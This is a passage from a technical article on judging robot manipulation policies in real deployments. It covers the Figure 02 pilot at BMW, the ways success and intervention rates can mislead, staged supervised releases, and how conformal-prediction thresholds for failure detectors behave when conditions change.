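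The longest factory record with published totals comes from BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a Figure 02 humanoid robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture. It had to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target position. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

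Figure measured placement accuracy as the share of cycles in which all three parts were loaded correctly. It aimed for more than 99 per cent per shift, with no human interventions. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* also describes these numbers as goals set in advance. Figure did not publish the rates the robot achieved.

The 90,000 parts work out to about 30,000 cycles, or 24 an hour, while the required cycle time of 84 seconds would allow almost 43. The robot might have waited for the line, paused for faults or worked slowly, but the totals don't show which. They also don't separate cycles the robot completed alone from those in which a person straightened a part. Figure does not specify how much of the control software was learned, so the record is stronger evidence about the hardware than about a policy.

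Assembly Magazine reports that BMW has since planned a pilot of humanoid robots in Germany for car production, batteries and components. That pilot could provide the missing data if BMW published achieved rates and interventions as well as totals.

| Deployment | Result at work | Human interventions | Earlier test of the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes | 56% of whole tasks | Counted as failures; no separate total quoted | No laboratory rate quoted |
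| Waste sorting, staged scene in offices | 93% | Not given | 92.7% in the classrooms |
| Waste sorting, everyday waste | 39–53% less misplaced waste by weight | Not given | None by weight |
| Figure 02 at BMW | More than 90,000 parts; success rate not published | Goal of zero; number not published | Not published |

No public data from these deployments track one unchanged policy through a sandbox, a shadow period and ordinary work using the same measure of success. The staged waste scene comes closest, but it has no shadow period and uses prepared waste. There is therefore no sound basis for a general rule such as "expect to lose 20 points after release".

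### Conditions that appear only at work

Some faults take many hours to develop. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02. Tight packing and heat put stress on its electronics. For the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. A policy trained on a healthy arm has no examples of a wrist motor that responds late after six hours of work, and a 20-minute sandbox run would not produce any.

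Robots of the same model also differ. Figure built calibration tools for the plant so its robots would perform consistently. Amazon's workcells had different arms, suction tools and surfaces, partly because the buildings imposed different constraints. If a knock moves one of the bin-picking cameras by 4 millimetres, version 2 may start to miss on that arm alone. The developers would notice the drop in that arm's success rate if they recorded results by arm and date, but an average over 50 arms could hide it.

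Lighting and materials change over months. A two-week release in June doesn't show how a robot will handle low winter sun or the boxes a supplier uses before Christmas. Li and colleagues found that retraining Amazon's model on more recent picks improved it. Their older training set was also smaller, with 230,000 picks instead of 395,000, so the improvement may come from having more data as well as newer data.

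People adapt to robots too. Suppose the person who fills the bin notices that version 2 performs poorly on tall heaps and begins to spread the bolts out. The success rate rises, although the skill is the same. When someone else takes over and tips the bolts in as before, the success rate falls again, and the reason isn't obvious from the camera and software logs. Recording who filled each bin, and how, would make such a change much easier to find.

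### What a success rate at work can leave out

Helpful operators can make a robot look better than it is. Here is an invented shift at the bin, in which 1,000 parts arrive:

- an operator removes 50 tangled parts before the robot tries them;
- the robot places 880 parts by itself;
- it places another 45 after a person frees or turns the part;
- it fails to place the remaining 25.

| What the report counts | Success rate |
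|---|---|
| Parts placed, out of parts attempted | 925 of 950 (97.4%) |
| Parts placed without help, out of parts attempted | 880 of 950 (92.6%) |
| Parts placed without help, out of parts that arrived | 880 of 1,000 (88.0%) |

All three figures are correct. A manager who wants to know how many parts reach the tray might use the first, while someone planning to remove the operator needs the last. A laboratory test normally has no operator to take away hard parts, so comparing its result with the first figure could make a skill seem to improve after release.

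Intervention rates have a related weakness, because they depend on the supervisor as well as the robot. A cautious supervisor may stop an arm that would have recovered, while a patient one may wait until it drops the part. If 1,000 supervised picks include 940 successes, 20 failures and 40 interventions, the success rate without help would have been between 94 and 98 per cent. The developers could narrow that range by rebuilding the scene of each intervention in the test cell and letting version 2 continue.

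Companies also choose which results to publish. Figure's release was unusually open. The company reported the number of failures, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video. Even so, an outsider cannot tell how many other tasks a company tried before choosing three, or whether another company ended a pilot early because the robot did badly. Published deployments therefore probably went better than the average deployment.

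### Supervised release

Operators usually begin a supervised release with a few arms, run them slowly and keep a person within reach of the stop button, but each of these precautions also changes the test conditions.

The faster a robot arm moves, the farther it travels before it responds to a new image. With the 127 ms delay that Wu and colleagues measured, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 6.4 centimetres before responding, but only 3.2 at half speed. Version 2 could therefore pass a slow release and begin to miss at full speed. If parts arrive on a belt, slowing only the arm does not reduce how far the parts move during the delay. The developers should test each increase in speed as a separate stage and record its success rate.

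Physical limits make supervision safer without relying on a person's reactions. Herzog and colleagues restricted the gripper to a box above the waste trays, cut movements short before any part of the robot except the fingers would hit something, and stopped all motion when the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons. Such a stop protects the arm but prevents observers from seeing what would have happened next. The developers should record these stops at the bin separately and count each as a failure unless version 2 then finishes the pick by itself.

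A release can also provide the paired comparison that public reports lack. The software could assign version 1 or version 2 at random to each new bin and keep that version running until the bin is empty. Both versions would then work under the same lamps, with the same supplier and supervisor, and each would have to pick from the disorder left by its own earlier picks. As in laboratory trials, the supervisor should not know which version is running. The bin is the unit of comparison, so 500 picks from ten bins are much weaker evidence than 500 picks from 100 bins.

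The log of each intervention should include the images and actions from the preceding seconds, the person's reason for stepping in, and what they did. Without the reason, ten stops for a loose camera look the same as ten stops for bad grasps. The developers also need to decide in advance how many interventions will trigger a rollback to version 1. *Governed Capability Evolution* used a simulated arm, so its rollback thresholds may not suit a real bin.

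### Alarms set from successful runs

One person cannot watch 50 arms closely. A failure detector scores how unusual or risky each moment of a rollout looks, and alerts a person when the score crosses a threshold. FAIL-Detect (2025) needs only successful runs for training. It condenses the policy's inputs and outputs into one score and uses a threshold that can vary over the course of the task. SAFE (2025) learns from a VLA's internal signals in both successful and failed runs, and is designed to recognise failures on tasks the detector was not trained on.

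Both detectors set their thresholds with conformal prediction, which turns a set of past scores into a limit with a known false-alarm rate. The simplest version uses one threshold for the whole pick:

1. The developers collect n successful picks that neither the policy nor the detector used in training.
2. They record the highest score in each pick and sort these n values from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, they take the value at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
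4. During work, the arm stops whenever the score exceeds that value.

With 99 successful picks and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th value. A new successful pick under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. The 5 per cent is an average over possible sets of 99 picks, and the rate for any one set will usually be between about 2 and 10 per cent.

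The method does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch, because the threshold is based only on successes. If version 2 fails in 20 of 1,000 picks and the detector catches 80 per cent of those failures, it raises 16 correct alarms and misses four failures. It also raises about 49 false alarms among the 980 successful picks, so about three in four alarms are false. When failures are rare, most calls to the supervisor can therefore be pointless even if the detection rate is good. The alarm must also come early enough to prevent the failure. Some scoring schemes count an alarm that sounds as the bolt hits the floor as a detection, although it is too late to prevent the drop.

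A threshold set at one site can be wrong for another. In the next example, scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations of the scores from successful picks. Dim light at the new site makes every successful pick look more unusual and raises its score by one unit, while failed picks average 2.5 units at both sites.

| Situation | Threshold | False alarms among successful picks | Failures caught |
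|---|---|---|---|
| Test cell | 1.64 | 5% | 80% |
| New site, same threshold | 1.64 | 26% | 80% |
| New site, threshold raised to restore 5% | 2.64 | 5% | 44% |

At the new site, the unchanged threshold produces about 255 false alarms per 1,000 picks, and a supervisor may start dismissing them without looking. Setting a new threshold from successful picks at the site restores the false-alarm rate, but the detector then misses more than half of the failures. The calibration would not reveal this because it includes no failed picks. The thresholds in *BOKBO* also stopped working as intended under stronger noise.

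A shift can also make failures look more ordinary. If a camera freezes on a familiar image, a detector that relies on that image may miss the fault. It may also miss an arm that never starts, as in Cowling's trials, because images of an arm at rest are familiar too. Simple checks that do not depend on the policy can catch both faults: a timer for arms that have not moved, a comparison of successive images, and a scale under the tray to show whether a part arrived.

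The developers can check for a shifted threshold before version 2 moves anything. During the shadow period, they can run an image-based detector on live inputs and count how often it would raise an alarm while version 1 is picking successfully. If it would do so in 26 per cent of those picks instead of 5, the live images differ from the calibration set. Some of that difference may come from how version 1 works, so they still have to set version 2's threshold from its own picks, with a person standing by.
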